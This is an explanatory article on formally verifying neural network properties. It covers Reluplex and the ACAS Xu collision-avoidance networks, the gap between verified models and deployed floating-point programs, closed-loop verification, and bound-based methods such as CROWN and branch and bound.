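# Verifying neural network properties by proof and numerical bounds: why it finds errors in the model but not mistakes in its execution

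## What it means to verify a neural network

Verifying a neural network means trying to prove that the trained network meets a precisely stated requirement for every input in some region, or to find an input that breaks it. It is a branch of formal verification, in which engineers prove facts about chips, compilers and operating system kernels instead of relying on testing alone. Researchers began working on neural network verification in earnest after finding, in the 2010s, that changes to an image could be too small for a person to notice and still change an accurate network's answer. An annual contest, VNN-COMP, has compared verification tools since 2020.

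### Networks, properties and verdicts

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as pixel values or sensor readings, and returns another list, such as a score for each class of object. It consists of layers of small units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum z through a simple nonlinear function. Most verification methods assume that this function is ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Training sets the weights, and verification starts after training, when the weights are fixed.

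A network small enough to check by hand has two inputs, a and b, and two ReLU units whose outputs it adds:

y = max(0, a − b) + max(0, b − a)

A *property* is a precise statement that if an input lies in a given region, the network's output meets a given condition. For example, a property might state that if a and b both lie between 0 and 1, then y is at most 1. A *counterexample* is an input in the region whose output breaks the condition. A *verifier* is a program that takes a network and a property and returns "holds", "violated" or "unknown".

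The proof for the toy network has two cases. If a is at least b, the second unit outputs zero and y = a − b, which cannot exceed 1 − 0 = 1. If b is larger, the same argument works with a and b swapped. The proof covers infinitely many inputs, which testing cannot do because it checks only the inputs somebody tried. Suppose the condition were stricter and required y to be at most 0.95. The input a = 1, b = 0 violates it, but violations occupy only 1/400 of the square's area, so a test of 100 random points will miss them all about 78% of the time.

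Verification can require a lot of computation because each ReLU unit can be on or off, so n units can mean up to 2ⁿ cases. For the most popular kinds of network, the problem is NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows a method that is fast in the worst case. Verifiers therefore use a *relaxation*, a simpler description that contains every possible behaviour of the network and some impossible ones. In the toy network, each unit on its own outputs something between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. That bound is correct but too weak, because it allows for both units reaching 1 at once, which never happens. A verifier that stopped there would have to return "unknown" for a true property. The best current tools split the region into pieces and try again on each. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) reports that these tools can handle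 networks of more than a million units for some properties, though going beyond a few million is still hard.

A verifier is *sound* if it answers "holds" only when the property is true, and *complete* if it can prove every true property, given enough time. Some researchers also require a sound verifier to produce only genuine counterexamples, but here the word covers only "holds" answers. Neither property is much use alone. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound, and *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) points out that a search for counterexamples that answers "holds" whenever it finds none is complete, since a true property has no counterexamples. The field takes wrong answers seriously, as the contest's scoring suggests. In 2025, a correct "holds" or "violated" earned 10 points, an "unknown" or a timeout earned nothing, and an incorrect result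 lost 150 points, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

The property that researchers study most is *local robustness*: every input within a set distance ε of a given input c receives the same class as c. In symbols,

‖x − c‖ ≤ ε  ⇒  argmax f(x) = argmax f(c)

where f is the network, argmax picks the class with the highest score, and ‖x − c‖ measures the distance between two inputs. For images the distance is often the largest change to any single pixel. A proof of local robustness is narrower than it may sound. It covers the neighbourhood of one input, and if the network misclassifies c, the proof shows only that it misclassifies the whole neighbourhood in the same way. Other properties come from the network's job, like the requirement that a collision avoidance network never report "clear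 of conflict" when another aircraft is dead ahead and closing.

### What changes when a machine does the arithmetic

The discussion so far treats the network as a function on real numbers, computed exactly, which is called the *theoretical network*. The *deployed network* is the program that computes this function with rounding on particular hardware and software.

Computers usually store non-whole numbers in floating-point form, s × 2ᵉ, with a limited number of binary digits for s. The double-precision format stores 52 of them, single precision 23. Up to 2⁵³, about nine quadrillion, every whole number has an exact double-precision form. Just above that only the even ones do, and the machine must round the rest. So the result of a sum can depend on the *summation order*, the order in which the machine adds the numbers. Szász and colleagues give this example in double precision:

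- 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0. The machine cannot store 2⁵³ + 1, rounds it to 2⁵³, and the 1 is gone before the subtraction.
- 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1.

They specify rounding downwards, but the usual rounding to the nearest number gives the same two answers. The number format also matters, since 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 in single precision and 1 in double. A network layer consists largely of long sums, so the same effects occur there. Ordinary weights rarely differ this much in size, and usually only the last few digits change. But Szász and colleagues deliberately chose weights that do differ this much, to defeat verifiers that rely on interval analysis.

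Even without an attacker, rounding can make a program violate a property that holds over the real numbers. Manino and colleagues give the example of SoftSign, x / (|x| + 1), which some networks use in place of ReLU. Over the real numbers, SoftSign never decreases as x grows, but in single precision it sometimes does. At x = 15 the program returns 0.9375, but at x ≈ 15.00000286 it returns about 0.93749994. Adding 1 to the second input gives a denominator just above 16, where single-precision numbers are twice as far apart as they are just below 16, and the machine rounds the denominator up enough to lower the quotient. A verifier that reasons about real numbers would report that the property holds, which is true of the mathematical function but not of the program.

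### From trained weights to a running system

Between training and use, a network passes through several forms:

1. The trained weights, in a framework such as PyTorch.
2. An exported file, usually in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a common format for moving networks between tools.
3. The verifier's model, which the verifier builds from that file, usually with real numbers in place of floating-point ones.
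4. The deployed program, which a converter or compiler builds from the exported file or straight from the weights.
5. The hardware that runs the program.
6. The surrounding system: the sensors and preprocessing that supply the inputs, and the software or people acting on the outputs.

The verdict applies only to item 3. The verifier's model is a side branch, since nothing passes through it on the way to the device, so "chain" describes the list only loosely. The model matches the running program only if both are faithful copies of the same original.

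A *model error* occurs when the theoretical network violates the stated property. An *execution mistake* occurs when the running system departs from the verified function because of rounding, conversion, compilers, configuration or hardware. A "holds" answer from a sound verifier rules out model errors for that property in the input region checked, but it doesn't prevent execution mistakes. Many of these are harmless because the output can change slightly without violating the property, but the proof doesn't guarantee that they will be.

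Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, call the distance between the verified object and the program that runs the "implementation gap". They complain that most publications in the field silently assume that guarantees about the exported file carry over to the original. Their causes of the gap include:

- **Unverified conversion.** Moving a network into ONNX is still largely manual, and no proof accompanies the result.
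- **Number formats.** Verifiers mostly reason about real numbers, while machines use 32-bit floating point or something shorter.
- **Parallel execution.** Processors split a long sum into parts that run at the same time, which can change the summation order. An ONNX file does not fix that order.
- **Automatic choice of algorithms.** The software picks whichever way of computing a layer is fastest for the current load. On graphics processors it may switch between four different methods for the same convolution, the weighted sum that image networks slide across a picture.
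- **Layer fusion.** To save time, the software merges neighbouring layers into one operation, which can round differently from the two it replaces.

They add rounding in mathematical libraries and low-level coding tricks, such as shifting all the inputs of a function by a constant to avoid overflow. They also list randomness in training, which seems out of place because it affects which weights training produces, and a verifier works on weights that already exist.

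Part of the problem is that the shared file format, ONNX, leaves room for interpretation. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, which describes a new version of the language researchers use to write properties, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) note that ONNX still has no formal semantics, that is, no exact mathematical definition of what each file computes. A working group formed in 2024 to define one for a subset of ONNX had announced no release date. Roy and colleagues also report that, because the old property language could refer to only one network, people commonly merged several files into one before verifying, and so verified a file they did not deploy.

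### How large the departures are

The measurements vary a great deal from link to link. For the export step, *Interoperability in Deep Learning* (Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues, 2023) examined 200 closed bug reports about the tools that convert PyTorch and TensorFlow networks to ONNX. A third of the reports concerned converted networks that behaved incorrectly, rather than other problems such as converter crashes. This figure is a share of reported failures, so it can't be used to estimate how often conversions go wrong.

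*One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (Rane, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on how converting a network to a deployed program affects its decisions. Rane converted four image classifiers and one text classifier using the documented settings of four deployment toolkits, then compared every decision with the original's on 7,854 images and 1,938 sentences. All 34 conversions that kept strict 32-bit arithmetic reproduced every decision. Developers also convert networks to 8-bit integers to save memory and time. The 8-bit image conversions that kept overall accuracy still changed 2.4% to 4.1% of decisions. In one case, the 8-bit version corrected 102 of the original's errors and introduced 114 new ones, so accuracy barely changed. Most of the changed decisions were on images where the original had only slightly preferred one class to another.

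The result for 32-bit arithmetic is reassuring about ordinary inputs, but it comes from a test, which checks only the inputs tried. A verification verdict covers every point in a region, including points almost exactly on the boundary between two classes, where a change in the last digit is enough to change the predicted class.

*Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) reports a larger gap for one image classifier, ResNet-152, which scored 76.6% under one toolkit and 72.0% under two others. It attributes the gap to number formats, rearranged layers and summation order together. Given Rane's result, summation order alone seems unlikely to explain a 4.6-point difference. In *Mind the Gap*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2025) generated 100,000 artificial networks and ran them on five makes of accelerator. Outputs matched those from NVIDIA's chip within a small tolerance 99.8% of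 the time on AMD's, 99.6% on Intel's, 95% on Huawei's and 86% on Apple's. To expose bugs, they built the networks from random pieces of real ones and fed them random inputs, so these rates will not carry over to a normal product. The causes might carry over, and they include faulty implementations of single operations, which are a separate problem from rounding.

### Carrying a proof across the gap

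In principle, a proof about the theoretical network can carry over to the deployed one. If every score from the deployed network stays within δ of the exact score, and the verifier has proved that the winning class leads by more than 2δ throughout the region, then the deployed network picks the same class everywhere in the region. Establishing a bound δ that holds for every input is the hard part.

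In *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025), Valot, Fabre and colleagues, engineers at Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, try something close to this for helicopter software. They distinguish four levels of increasing detail for describing a network: pure mathematics, the number format, the exact order of operations, and the assignment of operations to hardware. ONNX more or less reaches the first level. For each measure of accuracy, they work out how far the deployed outputs may drift before the network misses its requirement. For a network that estimates an aircraft's weight, the allowance was 0.008. On 4,288 samples, 32-bit code on an embedded processor drifted by at most 0.0000007, while the 16-bit format BF16 drifted by up to 0.02 and failed. These are measured maxima, though, and they leave a proof that covers all inputs to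 future work.

The more direct approach is to verify the deployed code itself, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues ran eight leading software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code, from single functions to networks of 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers were right on 11% of them and wrong on 3%. Integer arithmetic would help with part of the problem, because integers add up to the same total in any order unless they overflow, but verifiers would need different methods from those they use for real numbers.

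A system can fail without a model error or an execution mistake. The network may satisfy its property, and the machine may compute it faithfully, but the property may not capture what the system needs. Cordeiro and colleagues call one source of this problem the "embedding gap". People care about aircraft, switches and stopping distances, but the property can be stated only in terms of lists of numbers. Even a yes-or-no input has this problem. A developer encodes "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1, and to keep the problem tractable the verifier checks everything in between, including 0.97, which stands for nothing. A conclusion about the whole system requires two further proofs. One must show that the network's property implies the right behaviour once its inputs and outputs are translated into real quantities, and the other must show that this behaviour makes the larger program safe.

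So for any verified network, whether it steers an aircraft or answers questions in a chat service, we should ask which failures the verdict can and cannot rule out.

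## Aircraft collision avoidance: proved advisories and remaining collisions

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It tracks one nearby aircraft, the intruder, and once a second advises its own aircraft, the ownship, whether to turn. Engineers first worked out the advice by optimising over a model of possible encounters, and stored it in a table of more than 2 GB. That is a lot of memory for certified avionics hardware, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce the table in under 3 MB. These networks are the field's oldest benchmark, but they were an early prototype, so results about them don't establish how any system in service behaves.

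The prototype has 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units, 300 units in all, and takes five inputs:

- ρ, the distance to the intruder in feet
- θ, the direction of the intruder, as an angle from the ownship's heading
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's
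- v_own and v_int, the two speeds in feet per second

The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", weak left and weak right (turns of 1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and strong right (3 degrees per second). The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

### From an aviation requirement to a property

One requirement is that the system must not advise "clear of conflict" if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote this as property 3. The input region is:

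- 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800
- −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, which is within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead
- ψ ≥ 3.10, where π would be exactly the opposite heading
- v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960

The output condition is that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score.

This is much narrower than the English sentence. Both aircraft are flying at more than 1,000 km/h and are about a third of a mile apart. They close at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. A strong turn moves the ownship about 22 feet sideways in that time, so if they are at the same altitude, no advisory can keep them 500 feet apart. Property 3 is a sensible check that the network handles an obvious case, but satisfying it wouldn't prevent a collision in that case.

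### How Reluplex searches for a counterexample

Katz and colleagues built the verifier Reluplex, a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which is a program that checks whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true together. For property 3, every condition except the ReLUs is a linear equation or inequality. Trying every combination of ReLUs on and off would give up to 2³⁰⁰ linear problems.

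Reluplex starts from simplex, a standard method for linear problems. Simplex keeps a value, a lower limit and an upper limit for every variable. When a value lies outside its limits, simplex moves it back inside, then fixes any problems this causes in other variables. If a variable is outside its limits and no other variable can move within its own limits to help bring it back, the conditions cannot all hold.

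Reluplex gives each ReLU unit two variables, one for the sum going in and one for the value coming out. It lets them disagree with the ReLU rule for a while and repairs them later, as simplex does with limits. The worked example in the paper is essentially the toy network from the previous section, with a single input x in place of a − b:

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

Can y lie between 0.5 and 1 when x lies between 0 and 1?

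1. Every variable starts at 0. That is too low for y, so Reluplex raises y to 0.5.
2. Now y exceeds the sum of the two units' outputs, so Reluplex raises the first unit's output to 0.5.
3. The first unit has input 0 and output 0.5, which breaks the ReLU rule. Reluplex raises its input to 0.5.
4. That input has to equal x, so x becomes 0.5.
5. The second unit's input has to equal −x, so it becomes −0.5. Its output is already 0, as the ReLU rule requires. Every condition now holds, and the answer is yes.

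Reluplex doesn't always have to consider a unit's on and off cases separately. But repairs can repeat without reaching a solution, so after five repairs to the same unit it splits the problem in two, with the unit on in one half and off in the other. It also tightens the limits on the units' values as it works. If these limits show that a unit's input is always positive, the unit must be on and needs no split. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the units settled all the others. When a branch reaches a contradiction, Reluplex identifies which split caused it and can undo several splits at once. If every branch ends in a contradiction, there is no counterexample.

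Reluplex solved all eight simple test problems, taking at most 93 seconds on each, while the general-purpose SMT solvers Z3 and CVC4 solved none within the four-hour limit.

### Why no method is fast on every network

The problem is NP-complete because a proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network, and because a network can encode 3-SAT, which has no known fast general method. The task in 3-SAT is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause joins three terms with "or", like "A or B or not C".

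Katz and colleagues write true as 1 and false as 0. "Not C" becomes 1 − C, and a clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

This is 1 if any term is true and 0 if all three are false. Adding up the values for all n clauses gives a network whose output can reach n only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT puzzle.

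The construction also has to exclude input values between 0 and 1. The paper's expression for this doesn't work as printed, because it allows 0.5. Requiring x − max(0, 2x − 1) = 0 does work, so the result still holds.

### What held and what did not

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on one network and some on many.

| Property | Requirement | Networks | Held | Violated | Timed out |
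|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | Same situation: "clear of conflict" never scores worst | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| 3 | Intruder ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly than the ownship: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
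| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, last advisory weak left: "clear of conflict" or weak left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | Intruder near, last advisory weak right: strong left | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
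| 10 | Intruder far away (a different network): "clear of conflict" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In total, there were 130 proofs, 36 violations and 5 timeouts. All 36 violations are model errors in the sense used here, but only one indicated a fault in a network. The 35 violations of property 2 came from the networks' strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory. This bias turned out to be acceptable, so the property was wrong. For property 8, Reluplex found an input where the network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

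Reluplex produced the 130 proofs using double-precision arithmetic, because exact fractions would be at least ten times slower. It measures the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and rebuilds its equations if the error exceeds 0.000001. Katz and colleagues say that these checks increase confidence in the answers but do not guarantee soundness.

Reluplex was also slow. Its 41 proofs of property 1 took an average of 2.7 hours each. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still list ACAS Xu as a scored benchmark, with 186 questions about the same 45 networks. The time limits total six hours, an average of 116 seconds per question, so a tool that needed hours for each question would score nothing. NeuralSAT, which builds on the same SMT framework as Reluplex, came fourth of 13 tools. The winner relied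 on branch and bound, which the next section explains.

### From single advisories to whole flights

Each of the ten properties concerns a single run of a single network. In flight, each advisory turns the aircraft, which changes the inputs to the next run a second later. That run may also use a different network. Checking the network together with the motion it causes is called *closed-loop verification*.

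Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove that the whole prototype avoids collisions. An encounter starts with the intruder outside the system's range of 60,760 feet. It ends badly if the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation, a "near mid-air collision". The ownship can fly at 100 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder at up to 1,200. Bak and Tran chose assumptions that favour the system:

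- The sensors are perfect.
- The ownship follows every advisory exactly and at once.
- Both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies in a straight line.

A collision under these conditions can't be blamed on a noisy sensor, a slow pilot or a manoeuvring intruder.

Their method replaces the system with a *quantised* one, which rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid before running the network. The network then has a finite number of possible inputs, and the verifier can simply run it on each of them instead of reasoning about its ReLUs. The search goes backwards from the collisions:

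1. Divide all possible collisions into small sets. With a grid of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, there are 1,267,200 of them.
2. For each set, compute where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, given the last turn command.
3. Keep only the grid cells where a network would really have given that command.
4. Repeat. If nothing is left, that set of collisions is unreachable. If the search gets back beyond 60,760 feet, it has found a path to a collision.
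5. Replay the path in the original system, without the rounding. If the aircraft miss each other there, use a finer grid and try again.

The search usually took less than a minute to find a path, and the first ones also led to collisions in the original system. Bak and Tran describe four in detail:

- **A turn that was not enough.** The ownship flies at 140 feet per second and the intruder at 1,113. The system advises a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but 56 seconds later the aircraft are 309 feet apart. Even at that speed the ownship covers almost 8,000 feet in the time available, so it had room to get clear.
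- **A collision that the system caused.** The ownship has already left the path of an intruder coming up from behind. The system turns it back into the intruder's path.
- **A fast ownship.** At 964 feet per second, the ownship keeps turning right for the last few seconds and ends up 498.5 feet from the intruder. This is only just a near mid-air collision by the 500-foot definition.
- **A slow intruder.** The intruder flies at 390 feet per second. Shortly before the collision, its direction passes through straight behind the ownship, where the angle θ jumps from −π to π. The situation has hardly changed, but the network's input has gone from one end of its range to the other, and the advisory flips from weak left to strong right. Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the collision.

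Some of these collisions would have been hard to find by random testing. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters. When both aircraft started at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 collisions on average, nearly all with a slow ownship and a fast intruder. When they started at different altitudes, there were about 7 collisions in all 150 million runs. None of those had an ownship faster than 343 feet per second, but the backward search found a collision with the ownship flying at 964 feet per second.

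Under narrower conditions, with the ownship flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, Bak and Tran proved that the quantised system never reaches a collision. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. But those speeds are close to the speed of sound, so they exclude most unmanned aircraft. The proof also checks for collisions only once a second, and two aircraft closing at 2,000 feet per second can pass through the 500-foot collision zone between checks. Bak and Tran say that known methods could extend the proof to continuous time. The proof applies only to the quantised system, not to the original networks.

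A developer could avoid this last limit by deploying the quantised system itself, which would behave like a large lookup table. This would also help find execution mistakes. Because the system has finitely many inputs, the developer could in principle run the deployed program on every one and check that it gives the advisories the proof assumed.

### The missing step

Cordeiro and colleagues arrange the proof about the network and the two further proofs from the previous section as a chain of three lemmas:

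1. **Network:** the trained network has the network property.
2. **Solution:** any network with that property, combined with the translation of its inputs and outputs, behaves as required in real-world terms.
3. **Program:** with any component that behaves as required, the whole system is safe.

For ACAS Xu, the whole system includes the motion of the aircraft, and "safe" means no near mid-air collisions. (A general-purpose AI system has no such obvious definition of safety.) Reluplex provides the network lemma. The solution lemma is fairly easy here because the inputs are physical quantities, although the jump in θ shows that the translation can still cause problems. The program lemma is missing, and it can't be proved from properties like property 3, because networks that satisfy property 3 still steer the ownship into collisions. Property 3 didn't apply in the four collisions above, because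 it covers only ownships flying at 980 feet per second or more, and all four were slower.

In other systems, the solution lemma can be the hard one to prove. This is the embedding gap from the previous section, and *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025) explains why existing tools struggle with it. Neural network verifiers can't reason about arbitrary translation code, and interactive theorem provers, in which a person builds a proof that the computer checks, can't handle a property that spans thousands of inputs with no obvious meaning. The paper's tool, also called Vehicle, lets the developer state the property once in real units, then translates it for both kinds of program.

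They demonstrate all three lemmas on a simple case, a car on a straight road 6 units wide in a crosswind. The wind changes by at most 1 per time step, and the position sensor is off by at most 0.25. A small network c reads the current sensor value x and the previous one y, and adjusts the car's sideways velocity. The property that it must satisfy is

|x| ≤ 3.25 and |y| ≤ 3.25  ⇒  |c(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25

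It is possible to see by hand why this keeps the car on the road. If p is the car's current position and p′ its previous one, its next position is 2p − p′ plus the change in wind plus c(x, y). The property makes c(x, y) equal to −2x + y, give or take 1.25. So the positions cancel, except for the sensor errors, and the next position is at most

2 × 0.25 + 0.25 + 1 + 1.25 = 3

units from the centre, which is exactly the edge of the road. The network lemma and the program lemma fit together because somebody worked out what the car needed before choosing what to prove about the network. The sum leaves no allowance for rounding in the deployed controller, so in practice a developer would want to prove a limit slightly below 1.25.

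### Closed-loop verification in 2026

ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition for tools that verify systems with continuous motion, has a category for neural network controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the results for four tools on 12 benchmarks. These tools mostly work forwards, unlike Bak and Tran's search. They take a set of starting states, compute a set that contains every state the system could reach a moment later, and repeat the calculation from that set. Each computed set also contains some unreachable states, and this excess can grow with every step.

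Of the 12 problems, VerticalCAS is the nearest to the full ACAS Xu problem, which is not included. VerticalCAS is a related system that tells the pilot to climb or descend, and it has nine networks of 100 hidden units each. The ownship starts 129 to 133 feet above the intruder, descending towards it, and must stay more than 100 feet above or below it for ten seconds. The pilot can respond to an advisory with a range of accelerations, but the tools fixed the choice in advance.

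| Initial descent (feet per second) | Pilot takes the middle acceleration | Pilot takes the worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | Verified | Verified |
| 22.5 | Verified | Violated |
| 25.5 | Violated | Violated |
| 28.5 | Violated | Violated |

Each answer took less than half a second. The answers cover a four-foot band of starting heights and ten seconds of flight, whereas Bak and Tran tried to cover every encounter. A violation here is also less serious than a collision, because the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from meeting when the ten seconds end.

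The other benchmarks are small too. No controller has more than a thousand neurons or 12 inputs, far fewer than verifiers can handle when they check one run at a time. A spacecraft docking problem, in which the permitted speed depends on the distance to the target, went unsolved for another year. Simulated runs looked stable, but the set computed by one tool, CORA, grew out of control. JuliaReach, another tool, could prove the property only after the range of starting speeds was halved. The tools solved essentially the same problems as in 2025, some of them faster.

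A pendulum benchmark shows that a verification result can depend on the model of the system around the network. Three tools modeled the controller as updating its output every 0.05 seconds, as the benchmark specifies, and proved that it meets its requirement. The fourth, immrax, supports only controllers that respond continuously, and under that assumption the same network violates the requirement.

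## Image classifiers: proving robustness with numerical bounds

The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, while an image classifier has one for every colour value of every pixel. That makes 3,072 inputs for the small pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard test set with ten classes, and 150,528 for the photographs that the classifier VGG-16 takes. Verifiers for such networks usually start by computing numerical limits on the outputs, rather than the exact set of possible outputs, and check whether the limits are tight enough to prove the property.

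The property is usually local robustness, which means that no permitted change to an image alters the class the network gives it. For each other class, the verifier computes a lower bound on the margin, which is the original class's score minus the other class's score, over every permitted change. If all the bounds are positive, the property holds. The example below uses upper bounds, which work the same way with the signs reversed.

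### Interval bounds

The example network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which both lie between −1 and 1, and two ReLU units:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

How large can y get? The simplest method, *interval propagation*, replaces every number with a lowest and a highest value and carries these through the network layer by layer:

1. x₁ + x₂ lies between −2 and 2, and so does x₁ − x₂.
2. ReLU turns each of these ranges into 0 to 2.
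3. The sum lies between 0 and 4.

So y is at most 4. As with the toy network in the first section, this bound is loose because it is calculated as if both units could reach their maximum at once. The first needs x₂ = 1 to reach its maximum and the second needs x₂ = −1, but the intervals don't capture that both units depend on the same x₂. Every further layer can lose information in the same way, so in a deep network the intervals may become too wide to prove anything.

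The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) mentions that, in theory, there is another network with nearly the same behaviour for which intervals would be precise enough. But the known construction probably makes that network exponentially large.

### Linear bounds

A *linear relaxation* keeps track of how each unit depends on the inputs. ReLU itself is not linear, so the verifier encloses it between straight lines. Suppose the verifier already knows that a unit's incoming sum z lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the unit is always on and its output is z. If u is at most 0, the unit is always off and its output is 0. If l is below 0 and u above 0, the unit is *unstable*, and the upper line is

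ReLU(z) ≤ u / (u − l) · (z − l)

The upper line meets ReLU at both ends of the range. The verifier can use αz as the lower line, with any slope α from 0 to 1.

In the example, l = −2 and u = 2 for both units, so ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 2)/2. Adding the two upper lines gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

This time x₂ cancels, and the bound drops from 4 to 3.

CROWN, a widely used method of this kind, does the same in deep networks. It starts at the output and works back layer by layer, replacing each ReLU with a line, until it has a linear expression in the inputs. This expression is easy to minimize. If each pixel can change by up to ε and the coefficients are a₁, a₂ and so on, its lowest value is its value at the original image minus ε(|a₁| + |a₂| + …).

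The slopes α affect the lower bound on y but not the upper bound of 3, which uses only the upper lines. With α = 1 for both units, y ≥ 2x₁, so the lower bound is −2. With α = ½ it is −1, and with α = 0 it is 0, the true minimum. In a larger network the best slope varies from unit to unit, and a refinement called α-CROWN adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent, moving each one a little in the direction that improves the bound. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so if a verifier stops adjusting early, its bound is looser but still valid.

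### Why a better relaxation is not enough

These lines treat each unit separately, which can make the bounds loose. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, give the example of the network x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which outputs the larger of its two inputs. If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the true maximum is 1, but the linear relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5. Earlier work had shown that no ReLU network computing this function gets exact bounds from a relaxation that treats units one at a time.

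A verifier can also relax several units jointly. In the worked example, the tightest joint relaxation of the two units would give exactly 2, the true maximum. But Mao and colleagues prove that on some deeper networks even the tightest possible relaxation of each whole layer fails. Their example has three steps:

1. The first layer turns a square of inputs into a triangle with two spikes. The triangle has corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the spikes run along the axes to (2, 0) and (0, 2).
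2. The remaining layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, where u₁ and u₂ are the coordinates of a point in that shape. The lowest value in the shape is 1.
3. A convex relaxation has to include every point on a straight line between two points of the shape. So it includes (1, 1), halfway between the tips of the spikes, where the value is 0.

The verifier therefore can't prove a lower bound above 0. Multiplying the output weights by 1,000 makes the error 1,000 times as large, so no fixed limit on the error holds for all networks. Relaxing several layers together has the same weakness unless the relaxation covers the whole network, because inserting layers that merely copy their input can separate the two parts again. Mao and colleagues conclude that a complete verifier should use relaxations only as part of a method that also splits the problem.

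### Branch and bound

*Branch and bound* divides the problem into pieces, computes a bound for each, and divides again wherever the bound is too weak. This is how it proves that y is at most 2.5:

1. On the whole square the linear bound is 3, which is too high, so the verifier splits on the first unit.
2. If the first unit is off, y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and the upper line gives at most 2. This piece needs no further work.
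3. If the first unit is on, the bound is (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2, which still reaches 3 at x₁ = x₂ = 1. The verifier splits on the second unit.
4. If both units are on, y = 2x₁, which is at most 2.
5. If the first is on and the second off, y = x₁ + x₂, which is also at most 2.

Every piece now has a bound of 2. Running the network on x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 gives 2, so 2 is the true maximum. The verifier needed three pieces instead of four because the bound in step 2 was already tight enough.

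The bounds in these steps never used the conditions that define the pieces, such as x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0. Usually a verifier does need them. Suppose it wants a lower bound on y where the first unit is off and the second is on, so that y = x₁ − x₂. Over the whole square, this expression can be −2. But the second unit is on only if x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0. Subtracting β times that quantity, where β is zero or more, can only lower the expression within the piece, so

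y ≥ (x₁ − x₂) − β(x₁ − x₂)

With β = 0 the bound is −2, and with β = 1 it is the exact value, 0. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced these multipliers and optimises them together with the slopes. Earlier verifiers often passed the conditions to a general solver for linear problems, which is slow and runs badly on graphics processors.

Bounds that were quick to compute mattered more than careful splitting of the problem. On 100 robustness questions about one CIFAR-10 network, an older solver-based verifier took 2,368 seconds on average and ran out of time on 36%. The version from Wang and colleagues took 118 seconds on average and ran out of time on 3%. It examined about 200 times as many pieces of the problem but could bound many of them at once.

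The verifier α,β-CROWN combines the slopes and multipliers with branch and bound. It also adds constraints that link several units, and for smaller networks can use a mixed-integer encoding, which represents each unit's on or off state as a whole number. It won VNN-COMP in 2021, 2025 and 2026. The 2026 runner-up was Vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak (of the ACAS Xu study in the previous section) created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. According to Ladner and colleagues, Vibecheck solved 3,108 of the main track's 3,373 questions, and α,β-CROWN solved 3,164.

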